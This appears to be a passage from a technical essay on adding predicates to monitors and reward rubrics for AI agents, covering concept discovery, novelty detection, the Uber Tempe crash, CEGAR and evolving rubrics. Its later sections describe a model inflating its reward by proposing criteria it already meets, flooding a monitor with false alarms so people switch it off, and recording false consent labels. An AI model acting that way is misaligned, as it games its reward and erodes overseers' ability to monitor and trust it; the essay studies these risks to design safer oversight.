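Suppose the player asks why the character jumps over the skull instead of simply walking left. The game's simulator shows that walking left fails in that state, and the system looks for the reason:

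1. It lists the concepts that are absent from the failing state. These might be "has the key", "on the top platform" and "no skull to the left".
2. It samples other states in which walking left succeeds.
3. It crosses out any concept that is absent from one of those states, since walking left evidently doesn't require it.

The character can walk left without the key and on lower platforms, so the only remaining explanation is "no skull to the left". If the player had never supplied this concept, the system would have crossed out everything, so an empty list is a sign that a concept is missing.

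An empty list does not prove that a concept is missing, because the method assumes that an action requires every condition in a fixed set. Suppose the character could walk left if it had either a clear path or a sword. States with only a sword would eliminate "clear path", and states with only a clear path would eliminate "sword", so the list would end up empty even though it had included both concepts. A classifier's mistake can also eliminate the right concept, so Sreedharan and colleagues use probabilities instead of elimination when classifiers are unreliable.

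Once the list is empty, the system shows the player the failing state next to a successful one and prompts them to name a concept that is present only in the successful one. It then shows more successful states. If the concept is absent from any of them, the player has to suggest another. Naming a concept is easier if the first two states are similar, because there are fewer differences to consider.

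In the office, if the person saw two photographs of the doorway, one with papers on the floor and one without, they would soon answer "the floor is clear". If the second photograph showed a different room in daylight, they might answer "the lights are off", and ruling that out would take more photographs.

Spotting a difference between states is much easier for a person than listing every possible harm in advance. But there is no failing state to show them until somebody has objected to a run. The difference also has to be visible. Two screenshots of a $25 refund look the same even if one is the customer's second refund that day, so the person would need to see the history as well. The person also has to know the concept already. Sreedharan and colleagues knew of no general method for teaching people a concept they lack, such as one that only the machine has learned.

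### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

A *novelty detector* raises an alarm when an input seems unlike the training examples, even if nobody has complained. Many detectors reuse a neural network trained to sort inputs into known classes. Some measure how far the network's internal features for the new input are from those of the training examples, and others check whether the network scores one known class clearly higher than the rest.

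Neither signal reliably indicates a new class. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) show this by training a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then testing whether a distance-based detector could flag pictures of dogs. The detector's AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network had learned what separates cats from trucks, but its training never rewarded it for separating cats from dogs, so the two animals had largely overlapping features.

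As with labels, no detector can tell a dog from a cat using only features that are the same for both. To estimate this loss in larger networks, Li, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier on features from both known and new images, an advantage a real detector would not have. Even this classifier made mistakes on the harder sets of new images.

Keeping only the most useful features also improved a standard distance-based detector by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best features for detecting one kind of new image made the detector worse at detecting others, so engineers would need to know which kind they were looking for.

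Novelty is also a poor guide to importance. Ordinary photographs of the office contain plenty of paper, so a detector trained on them would not flag the stack of paper in the doorway. It might flag a new pot plant or a change in the lighting.

### Asking for a name at run time

A person can sort the important alarms from the rest. Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (2020), in *Into the Unknown*, built a monitor that asks for the correct class whenever it raises a warning. The monitor groups the features of each known class into clusters. For a new input with features p, it takes the class that the network predicts and computes the distance to each of that class's clusters,

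d = maxᵢ |cᵢ − pᵢ| / rᵢ,

where c is the centre of the cluster and rᵢ its radius in dimension i. It warns if the smallest of these distances exceeds a threshold, which starts at 1. If the person replies that the network was right, the monitor can raise the threshold. If the person names a new class, the monitor saves the example, and once it has enough of them, it retrains a copy of the network to recognize the class.

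Lukina and colleagues tested this on five sets of images, such as handwritten digits and traffic signs, with networks that initially knew about half the classes. Between 67% and 81% of the monitor's warnings were correct, compared with 29% to 50% for random warnings. The monitor missed at most one class on three of the sets, and learned 37 of 43 classes and 42 of 47 on the other two.

This took a lot of human work, with a budget of 1,960 to 11,280 questions per set. The retrained networks were also less accurate than networks trained on all the classes from the start. On one set of colour photographs, the retrained network was 54% accurate, compared with 79% for the network trained on all the classes.

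As with the coffee sensor, a larger share of the warnings would be false if new classes were rare. If 80% of a monitor's warnings are correct when half the inputs are new, less than 4% would be correct if only one input in 100 were new. Lukina and colleagues leave rare novelties to future work, but inputs that require a missing predicate are likely to be rare in a system that has passed its tests.

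### Discovering categories without labels

A program can also look for new categories by grouping similar records, with no category names given in advance. *OpenCML* (2025) describes a way to do this for the intentions behind people's statements. Its method sets aside statements that match no known intention, then sorts them into new categories by *hierarchical clustering*, which builds larger groups out of similar smaller ones. For a refund agent, one group might contain requests to pay the money to a different card. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) discusses *open-world recognition*, in which a system keeps discovering categories this way and learns each one when it has enough labelled examples.

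Grouping traces can't separate runs that have the same labels, so the records have to contain more than the labels. Video, full tool outputs or a model's internal features might separate these runs, but a program that groups by similarity may sort the office videos by something irrelevant, such as time of day.

Engineers could combine this approach with the equal-trace test to guide the search. They could take runs that share a trace but got different verdicts, then look for an internal feature that is active in all the bad runs and none of the good ones, or the reverse. They would need enough verdicts to make a chance match unlikely. If each of the 16,000 features available to GateWatch were active in a random half of the runs, about 31 would fit ten verdicts perfectly by chance. With 20 verdicts, the expected number falls to 0.03.

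### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a point with no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published the car's record of what it had detected.

The software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other". It predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a typical goal for its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along the lane. The software assigned no goal to objects classed as "other" and treated them as stationary. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could predict that they would cross if it classified them as pedestrians for long enough to measure their movement. The software stopped using an object's past positions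 whenever the object's class changed.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
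| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

By the last row, the software could no longer avoid her within its braking limits. It was designed to hold back emergency braking for one second, and then to brake hard only if that would prevent a collision. The human operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been streaming a television show on a phone. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

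The record shows a labelling error, because "pedestrian" was on the list and the software never applied it to her. It also shows a missing concept, because the design did not account for jaywalking. The NTSB is not entirely clear about how the two are related. In one place it attributes the wrong classification to the lack of a crosswalk, but elsewhere it writes that the software could identify pedestrians and merely did not account for jaywalking.

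The equal-trace test could have exposed both problems. At 3.9 seconds, the woman had the same class and predicted path as a car driving along the next lane, but anyone watching would have judged the two situations differently. Checking the labels would have revealed the wrong class. To find the missing concept, reviewers would have needed to compare two correctly classified pedestrians away from a crosswalk, one waiting at the kerb and one about to step out. Such pairs may well have existed, since Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and operators said they occasionally encountered people crossing mid-block.

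Uber already trained its operators to prepare for jaywalkers, so comparing that training material with the software's list of goals would have been enough to show that the concept was missing. Showing engineers a pair of scenes and asking what differed would probably also have produced the word "jaywalking" at once.

A novelty detector would have added little, because the software had already classed the object as "other" 5.2 seconds before impact. That class was a warning that the object was unfamiliar, but the software then treated the object as stationary. Asking a person for the right class would have required an attentive operator who could answer within a few seconds. A simple rule over the existing labels might have done more, such as slowing the car whenever a nearby object kept changing class.

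Clustering recorded paths might have revealed a group of mid-block crossings, but only if it used the raw sensor data. The software's own tracking would have broken a crossing like this one into a series of fragments, several of which would have looked stationary.

After the crash, Uber changed its software so that pedestrians could be assigned the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, and so that an object's past positions were kept when its class changed. Uber then ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. The software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 seconds before that time. The simulation included all the changes at once, so it doesn't show how much the new goal contributed. The goal alone would not have helped,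 because the original software never recognized the woman as a pedestrian.

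## Adding predicates without losing old guarantees

Once engineers have found a missing concept, such as jaywalking or scattered papers, they have to add it to a system whose rules people already rely on. How they add it determines whether those rules keep working.

### When old verdicts stay the same

Suppose engineers add the predicate "papers" to the office robot's vocabulary AP, and it is true when the robot has just scattered some papers. This gives a larger vocabulary AP′ and a new labelling function L′. The extension is *conservative* if, for every step,

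L′(s, a, s′) ∩ AP = L(s, a, s′).

In other words, deleting the new predicates from a new label always gives back the old label. Every formula over AP then gets the same verdict on every trajectory as before. The proof starts with the smallest formulas:

1. An old predicate is in the new label at some position exactly when it was in the old label there.
2. "Not" and "and" depend only on whether smaller formulas are true at the same position, while "next" and "until" also depend on later positions. The new trace has as many positions as the old one, so none of these results can change.

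*Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (Rümmer, 2026) uses the same condition to define an extension of a logical language. The extension may add symbols but must interpret the existing ones as before.

The trip that scattered the papers now has the trace { }, {coffee}, { }, {papers}, {office}, and the same trip across a clear floor still has an empty label at the fourth position. The old reward machine gives both trips a reward of 1. A monitor for the new formula G ¬papers rejects only the trip that scattered the papers.

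Adding a predicate can easily break the condition by accident. If one image classifier must choose a single class for each object, adding the class "papers" can change which objects it calls decorations. A separate detector for papers avoids this. Logging can also break the condition. Suppose a refund agent must send a confirmation within two steps of a refund, and it complies with the trace {refund}, { }, {confirmation}. If the software gives a new predicate "receipt" its own entry, the trace may become {refund}, { }, {receipt}, {confirmation}, where the confirmation comes one step too late. A program that moves to *done* when the label equals {office} will not do so when the label is {office, papers}, so it should delete the new predicates before it compares labels.

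A conservative extension also preserves old mistakes. If the coffee sensor was wrong a third of the time when it fired, it still is.

### What changes anyway

Each new predicate doubles the number of possible labels. With twenty predicates there are more than a million labels, so it is impractical for software to list a transition for each one. The software can instead define transitions by conditions such as "office and not decoration", which cover many labels at once.

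Engineers can evaluate the new predicate on past runs only if they kept the original recordings, not just the traces. Missing history also affects a rule about earlier events if engineers install it in the middle of a session. For example, a monitor for "no refund before an identity check" would raise a false alarm if the check took place before the monitor started.

A shield for the old formula still enforces that formula, but it won't keep papers from scattering until engineers rebuild it with a model that predicts when they will. The rebuilt shield allows a subset of the old safe positions, so the old safety guarantee still holds, but the robot may no longer be able to do its job. In the office with the ramp, if there are papers at both C2 and D2, the safety game leaves four cells on the coffee machine's side and three on the office's side, with no permitted route between them. Every remaining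 cell still has a safe move, so the algorithm reports no problem. Engineers would notice the conflict only if they also checked that the robot could reach the office.

Rules can conflict in software as well. A company might require the agent to email a confirmation for every refund and later forbid it to email personal details. If every confirmation contains the customer's address, the agent can't follow both rules after issuing a refund. Both monitors will still give correct verdicts, but somebody has to decide which rule takes priority.

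Retraining can do more damage. Suppose the robot has no shield, and its reward is 1 for a delivery and −4 for a broken vase. Engineers then add a penalty of 0.2 for scattering papers and retrain it.

| Route | Expected return before | Expected return after |
|---|---|---|
| Down the ramp | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Through C2 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Along row D | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The robot never broke a vase on its old best route, through C2. Its best route now goes down the ramp, where it breaks one on every twentieth trip. The extension is conservative, so G ¬decoration has the same verdict on each trajectory as before, but the robot now produces different trajectories. A shield for G ¬decoration would have blocked the ramp regardless of the rewards, which is a good reason to enforce old requirements separately before training on new ones.

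### Adding only the predicates a proof needs

Since each predicate adds overhead, engineers need a way to choose which ones to use. Program verification has a well-developed method for this, *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement* (CEGAR). Its purpose is to prove that a system can never reach an error, using as few predicates as possible.

The method groups together all states of the system that have the same truth values for the current predicates. With k predicates there are at most 2^k groups. One group can lead to another if any state in the first can lead to any state in the second. The grouped system can therefore do everything the real one can and perhaps more, so if it can't reach an error, neither can the real system. As Rümmer describes it, the method then works as follows:

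1. Start with a few predicates, or none.
2. Search the grouped system for a path from a starting state to an error. If there is none, the proof is complete.
3. If there is a path, use a solver to check whether the real system can follow it. If it can, the error is real.
4. If it can't, work out why, add predicates that express the reason, and return to step 2.

The new predicates in step 4 come from *Craig interpolants*. An interpolant for a point on the path is a formula that follows from the path up to that point, contradicts the rest of the path, and uses only symbols that appear in both parts.

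Suppose the robot starts at A1, its program never moves it right from A1 or up from the office, and an engineer wants to prove that the robot never breaks the vase.

| Round | Predicates | Path to a broken vase in the grouped system | Why the robot can't follow it | Predicate added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vase broken | Intact, then broken | No single move from A1 breaks the vase | At A3 |
| 2 | Vase broken, at A3 | Not at A3, then at A3, then broken | No single move from A1 leads to A3 | On the ramp |
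| 3 | Vase broken, at A3, on the ramp | None | – | – |

The proof succeeds in round 3 because the program never enters the ramp from outside. The proof uses three predicates, none of them about coffee or the office.

*Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000) introduced the method and tested it on a Fujitsu hardware design with about 500 latches, the circuits that store single bits. It remains important to keep the list of predicates short because the computation needed for the abstraction grows at least exponentially with their number, as Jhala and McMillan (2006) point out in *A Practical and Complete Approach to Predicate Refinement*. *Heuristics for Selecting Predicates for Partial Predicate Abstraction* (2018) found that one variant of the method reached a conclusion more often when it tried new predicates one at a time than when it added every predicate a failed path suggested.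 Some tools also keep a separate list for each part of a program. Similarly, a refund agent's monitor could evaluate its refund predicates only when the agent calls the refund tool.

In monitoring, a natural counterpart to the false path in step 4 is a pair of runs with the same trace but different human verdicts. Engineers could add a predicate that separates the pair, then look for another pair. But CEGAR starts with a definition of the error. The engineer in the example asked about the vase, so no number of rounds would have produced the predicate "papers".

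In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a similar loop on rubrics, with language models instead of the solver. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious flaw, such as naming Paris as the capital of France but placing it in Asia. If a separate judge confirms the flaw, another model repairs the rubric. The system accepts the repair only if the flawed answer no longer gets full marks and a reviewing model agrees that the other valid criteria are intact. After up to seven rounds, the rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time on average across nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt and 74.0% for the best rival method.

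This is a useful gain, but the protection for old criteria is weaker than in CEGAR, which only adds predicates. Here a repair can reword the existing criteria, and a model judges whether they still work, without a proof. The loop also ends when the attacking model can't come up with more attacks, but a stronger model might.

### When another predicate makes a monitor worse

A predicate that catches real violations can still make a monitor less accurate by adding false alarms. Xu derives an exact condition for when this happens in a monitor that compares two runs and raises an alarm if they differ on any channel it watches, such as the refund amount or the wording of a message.

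Each violation affects exactly one channel. Channel j has a share p_j of the violations and differs between harmless runs with probability q_j. If P is the total share of the watched channels, and β is the probability that none of them differs harmlessly, then

balanced accuracy = ½(1 + Pβ).

Adding a channel with share p and false-alarm rate q changes P to P + p and β to β(1 − q). This helps exactly when (P + p)(1 − q) > P, which is the same as

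p(1 − q)/q > P.

The formula also applies to a list of predicates on single runs if each one always catches its own kind of violation. Suppose the existing predicates cover 50% of violations with a 2% false-alarm rate, and a new one would cover another 10%.

| Monitor | Violations caught | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing predicates | 51.0% | 2.0% | 74.5% |
| With a new predicate, q = 5% | 62.8% | 6.9% | 77.9% |
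| With a new predicate, q = 30% | 72.6% | 31.4% | 70.6% |

The monitor catches slightly more than its predicates cover because some false alarms happen to occur in bad runs. The new predicate breaks even at a false-alarm rate of 16.7%. If the existing predicates already covered 90% of violations, the break-even rate would be 10%, so a new predicate needs a lower false-alarm rate as the list covers more violations.

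The calculation assumes that the channels vary independently. If false alarms tend to coincide, perhaps because one confusing tool output sets off several predicates, the new predicate adds fewer false alarms than the formula implies. Balanced accuracy also weights the two error rates equally. If one run in 100 is bad, the predicate with q = 5% catches about 12 more violations in 10,000 runs and raises about 485 more false alarms. Adding it is worthwhile only if missing a violation is at least 41 times as bad as a false alarm.

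Xu's experiments show how severe the trade-off can be. Monitors that compared only the requested piece of information caught 99.7% of leaks in that piece but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the response. When they looked for any difference, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but flagged 75.7% of clean traffic. Xu concludes that lowering q matters more than watching more channels. For a refund agent, comparing the amounts in two messages would cause far fewer false alarms than comparing their wording.

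### Rubrics that change during training

The best experimental evidence on extending a list comes from rubrics, because developers can change them while a model is learning and measure the result. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) keep the original criteria and add new ones. For each question, their method, OnlineRubrics, takes eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the model in training and one from an earlier version of it. OpenAI's o3-mini lists differences between the answers that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. About eight new criteria remain after duplicates are removed.

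They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on questions with human-written rubrics. The table compares training on those rubrics alone with the version of OnlineRubrics that takes the second answer from the previous training step.

| Test | Human-written rubrics only | With added criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out general questions, rubric score | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| Held-out expert questions, rubric score | 39.2 | 41.5 |
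| AlpacaEval, win rate | 46.4% | 55.0% |
| AlpacaEval, win rate adjusted for length | 28.0% | 30.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond, science questions | 36.2% | 38.1% |

People wrote all the rubrics for the held-out questions, so the first two rows suggest that the new criteria did not displace the kinds of things people had already asked for. The gain on AlpacaEval, where a model compares answers to everyday requests, shrinks from 8.6 points to 2.4 after adjusting for length, so much of it may reflect longer answers. Comparing pairs of answers did help, since asking o3-mini for new criteria based on single answers gave an AlpacaEval win rate of only 48.1%.

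Rezaei and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for adding criteria. If the true reward is a weighted sum over a complete list of criteria, the error in each training update is at most a constant times the total weight of the missing ones. Adding a criterion from the complete list lowers this limit. The result doesn't cover adding criteria outside that list.

When OnlineRubrics adds criteria, it keeps the verdicts on the old ones but changes their share of the reward, because it divides the score by the total weight. In the earlier example about a baby's fever, advice on when to seek urgent care counted for 10 of 20 points. If new criteria add 20 points, that advice counts for a quarter of the reward instead of half.

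Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, take almost the opposite approach, rewording and reweighting the existing requirements without adding any. They are concerned that a verifier often credits an answer for things it doesn't contain. When they deleted the content that a criterion required, GPT-4o mini still gave credit 82.0% of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini did so 69.8% of the time.

MetaRubric trains the model in stages. After each stage, it gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the model fails most, within limits that stop a minor criterion from outweighing an essential one. It also proposes clearer wording for the criteria, and accepts a revision only if judgements made with the new wording agree better with a panel of reference judgements on held-out answers and a separate review finds the requirement unchanged. During training, it requires evidence in the answer before giving credit.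 On PubMedQA, a test about medical research abstracts, three small models trained this way were between 6.0 and 20.4 percentage points more accurate than when trained with a fixed rubric and an ordinary judge.

Rewording a predicate is meant to change verdicts that were wrong, so it cannot guarantee that old labels stay fixed. The panel and the review replace that guarantee.

The latest version of a list may not be the best. When Fan and Yoon trained a fresh model on the final rubric and kept that rubric fixed, it scored 9.04 on a hard medical benchmark. The full method scored 13.02, and ordinary training on the original rubric scored 10.56. The final rubric may have suited the mistakes of a nearly trained model better than those of one just starting training. Fan and Yoon ran each configuration only once, so the differences could also be partly due to chance.

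Other methods drop criteria. *SERPO* (2026) regularly removes those that least distinguish strong answers from weak ones. *RARE* (2026) shows that, as training continues, more and more of the original criteria have at some point given all eight sampled answers full credit. The model learns nothing from such a criterion on those answers, which makes dropping it tempting.

A rule that an agent never breaks is still worth keeping in a monitor, because the agent's behaviour may change. A well-trained robot never violates G ¬decoration, for example, but the monitor would need that rule to catch a later violation. Deleting the rule from a reward has a similar risk, because the model is then no longer penalised for returning to the old fault. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) partly deals with this by making some criteria dormant and reactivating them if the failures return. *EvoRubric* (2026)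 keeps a base rubric fixed and adds and removes criteria only in a separate pool, which is closer to a conservative extension.

### Who proposes and who approves?

It makes sense to accept suggested predicates from any source, including people, outside models and the agent itself. Approving them needs more care, because a harmful criterion can look sensible. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) had a language model add a plausible but harmful criterion to good rubrics, then asked two other models which version was better. The table shows the two models' accuracy on three benchmarks, in percent.

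| Judge | What it compared | RubricBench | HealthBench | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | The rubrics | 72 | 40 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Answers that follow them | 84 | 91 | 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | The rubrics | 36 | 15 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Answers that follow them | 77 | 76 | 65 |

The judges did worse than chance in five of the six rubric comparisons, perhaps because a longer list looks more thorough. They did much better when they could see what each rubric led to.

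*Rubrics on Trial* accepts a new criterion only if it passes two tests. In the first, a model writes an answer that meets the criterion, then edits it to break the criterion, and the original must be better. In the second, a model writes the best answer it can that breaks the criterion, then edits it to meet the criterion, and the edited version must be better. The second test rejects criteria that describe only one of several ways to do a good job.

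Suppose the office robot scatters papers in C2, and someone then proposes "never enter C2". A trip that avoids C2 is better than one that goes through it and scatters papers, so the proposal passes the first test. But the best trip through C2 crosses a clear floor, and changing it to avoid C2 only makes it longer. The proposal therefore fails the second test, while "never scatter papers" passes both.

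The risks are greater when the monitored system supplies its own predicates. In EvoRubric, the model in training also writes new criteria, but the base rubric, the grader and the model that checks proposals all stay fixed. Without such protections, a model could raise its score by proposing criteria it already meets. For example, an answer to the fever question that leaves out urgent care scores 10 out of 20, or 0.5. If the model adds criteria worth 20 points that the answer already meets, the score rises to 30 out of 40, or 0.75, though the answer is no better. This could happen without any intent to cheat, because training would favour proposals that led to higher rewards. EvoRubric scores the base rubric separately, which at least keeps the missing advice visible.

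An agent that can only propose extra prohibitions has fewer ways to weaken its own oversight, but it could still propose predicates that cause so many false alarms that people switch the monitor off. An agent can also supply a false label for a good predicate, as the shop agent might by falsely recording that a customer consented.

An agent's suggestions are still worth considering, because it may have noticed something that no engineer has. A robot that reports "there is paper on the floor" has done the hardest part of adding a predicate. Somebody else should then test the predicate, write a labelling function that uses evidence the robot doesn't control, and decide how much weight the predicate gets.

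### New words for machine concepts

An agent may also use concepts for which people have no word. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should coin new words, or *neologisms*, both for machine concepts they need to learn and for human concepts they want to teach machines. They cite as an example the chess concepts that researchers extracted from the program AlphaZero and taught to four top grandmasters. New words also help people avoid assuming that a machine concept matches a familiar human one, as they might if they used the word "sentiment" for a part of a network that responds to cheerful text.

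Hewitt and colleagues accept that people may be able to describe any concept they understand in existing words, but consider long descriptions too cumbersome to combine and reuse, as if people had to describe a house every time they mentioned one. Others expect human and machine concepts to converge as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues expect them to diverge once machines surpass people, which seems more plausible for chess strategies than for everyday ideas such as paper on a floor.

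Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only its *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. This is a conservative extension of the model, because everything else stays frozen and the model behaves exactly as before unless someone uses the new word. In one small test, a model asked to guess a number from 1 to 9 kept choosing 5 or 7, and had about a 20% chance of finding the right number in 100 guesses. A new word for "diverse" made its guesses much more varied.

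A larger follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), tested new words for seven concepts, including short answers, flattery and wrong answers. On average, the words produced 92% of the intended change in a small model's answers. The researchers also asked the model what each word meant, then tested its explanation by putting it in the prompt in place of the word. Long explanations, which another model compiled from the replies, produced 83% of the intended change on average, while the model's first one-word synonym produced 25%.

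Some synonyms that made no sense to people still worked on models. The model produced "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant "one sentence long". Asking it for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4.

People who approve predicates by name can misread them. Someone who read that an agent's answer was "lack" might think it was missing something, when the model used the word for short answers. Checking examples where the predicate is true and examples where it is false is safer. These experiments measured how well new words steer a model, but a monitor also needs a labelling function that decides whether the concept is present in a completed run.

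### Is every extended list incomplete again?

A sceptic might object to the whole approach on the grounds that any finite list of predicates leaves out something that matters, so adding more never solves the problem.

In a closed model, a fixed set of predicates can cover every possible harm. The simple office has 216 combinations of robot position and paper condition. Eight predicates allow 256 labels, enough to give each combination its own, and two more can record which of the four moves the robot made. These ten predicates describe everything that can happen in the model, including any harm. But the real office also contains things the model leaves out, such as wet floors, sleeping dogs and whatever people bring in later.

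Program verification is a better comparison, because its lists of predicates can also grow forever. Suppose a counter starts at 0 and only goes up, and someone wants to prove that it never equals −1. A refinement method might add "the counter is 0", then "the counter is 1", then "the counter is 2", ruling out one more path each time without ever finishing. The predicate "the counter is at least 0" completes the proof at once. Jhala and McMillan report that the methods of their time often failed this way on simple examples, and they present one that is guaranteed to find enough predicates if they exist. Terauchi and Unno write in *Relaxed Stratification* that existing methods with such a guarantee have to search within a finite language of predicates.

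The list "never enter C2, never enter D2, …" grows for the same reason as the list about the counter, and "never scatter papers" stops it from growing. Some of the regress comes from choosing predicates that are too specific. But a verification guarantee also requires a fixed property to prove. People's verdicts on an agent's behaviour aren't written down as a formula, and they may change, so engineers can't prove that a list for the real office is complete.

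Extending the list may still be useful. In the earlier example from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a robot divides nine units among three goods and maximizes only the goods on its list. The table gives the true value for shorter and longer lists. The middle column uses square roots and a minimum of 0 for each good, and the last column uses −e^(−x) and a minimum of −10.

| Goods left off the list | True value, mild losses | True value, severe losses |
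|---|---|---|
| b and c | 3.00 | About −44,000 |
| c | 4.24 | About −22,000 |
| None | 5.20 | −0.15 |

When losses are mild, each addition makes people better off, and an incomplete list can be good enough. The sceptic's argument is strong only when losses are severe. Adding b then halves the damage but still leaves a catastrophe, because the robot takes everything it can from c. In that case, limiting how hard the agent optimises, or how much it can change at all, would protect people better than waiting for the next predicate.
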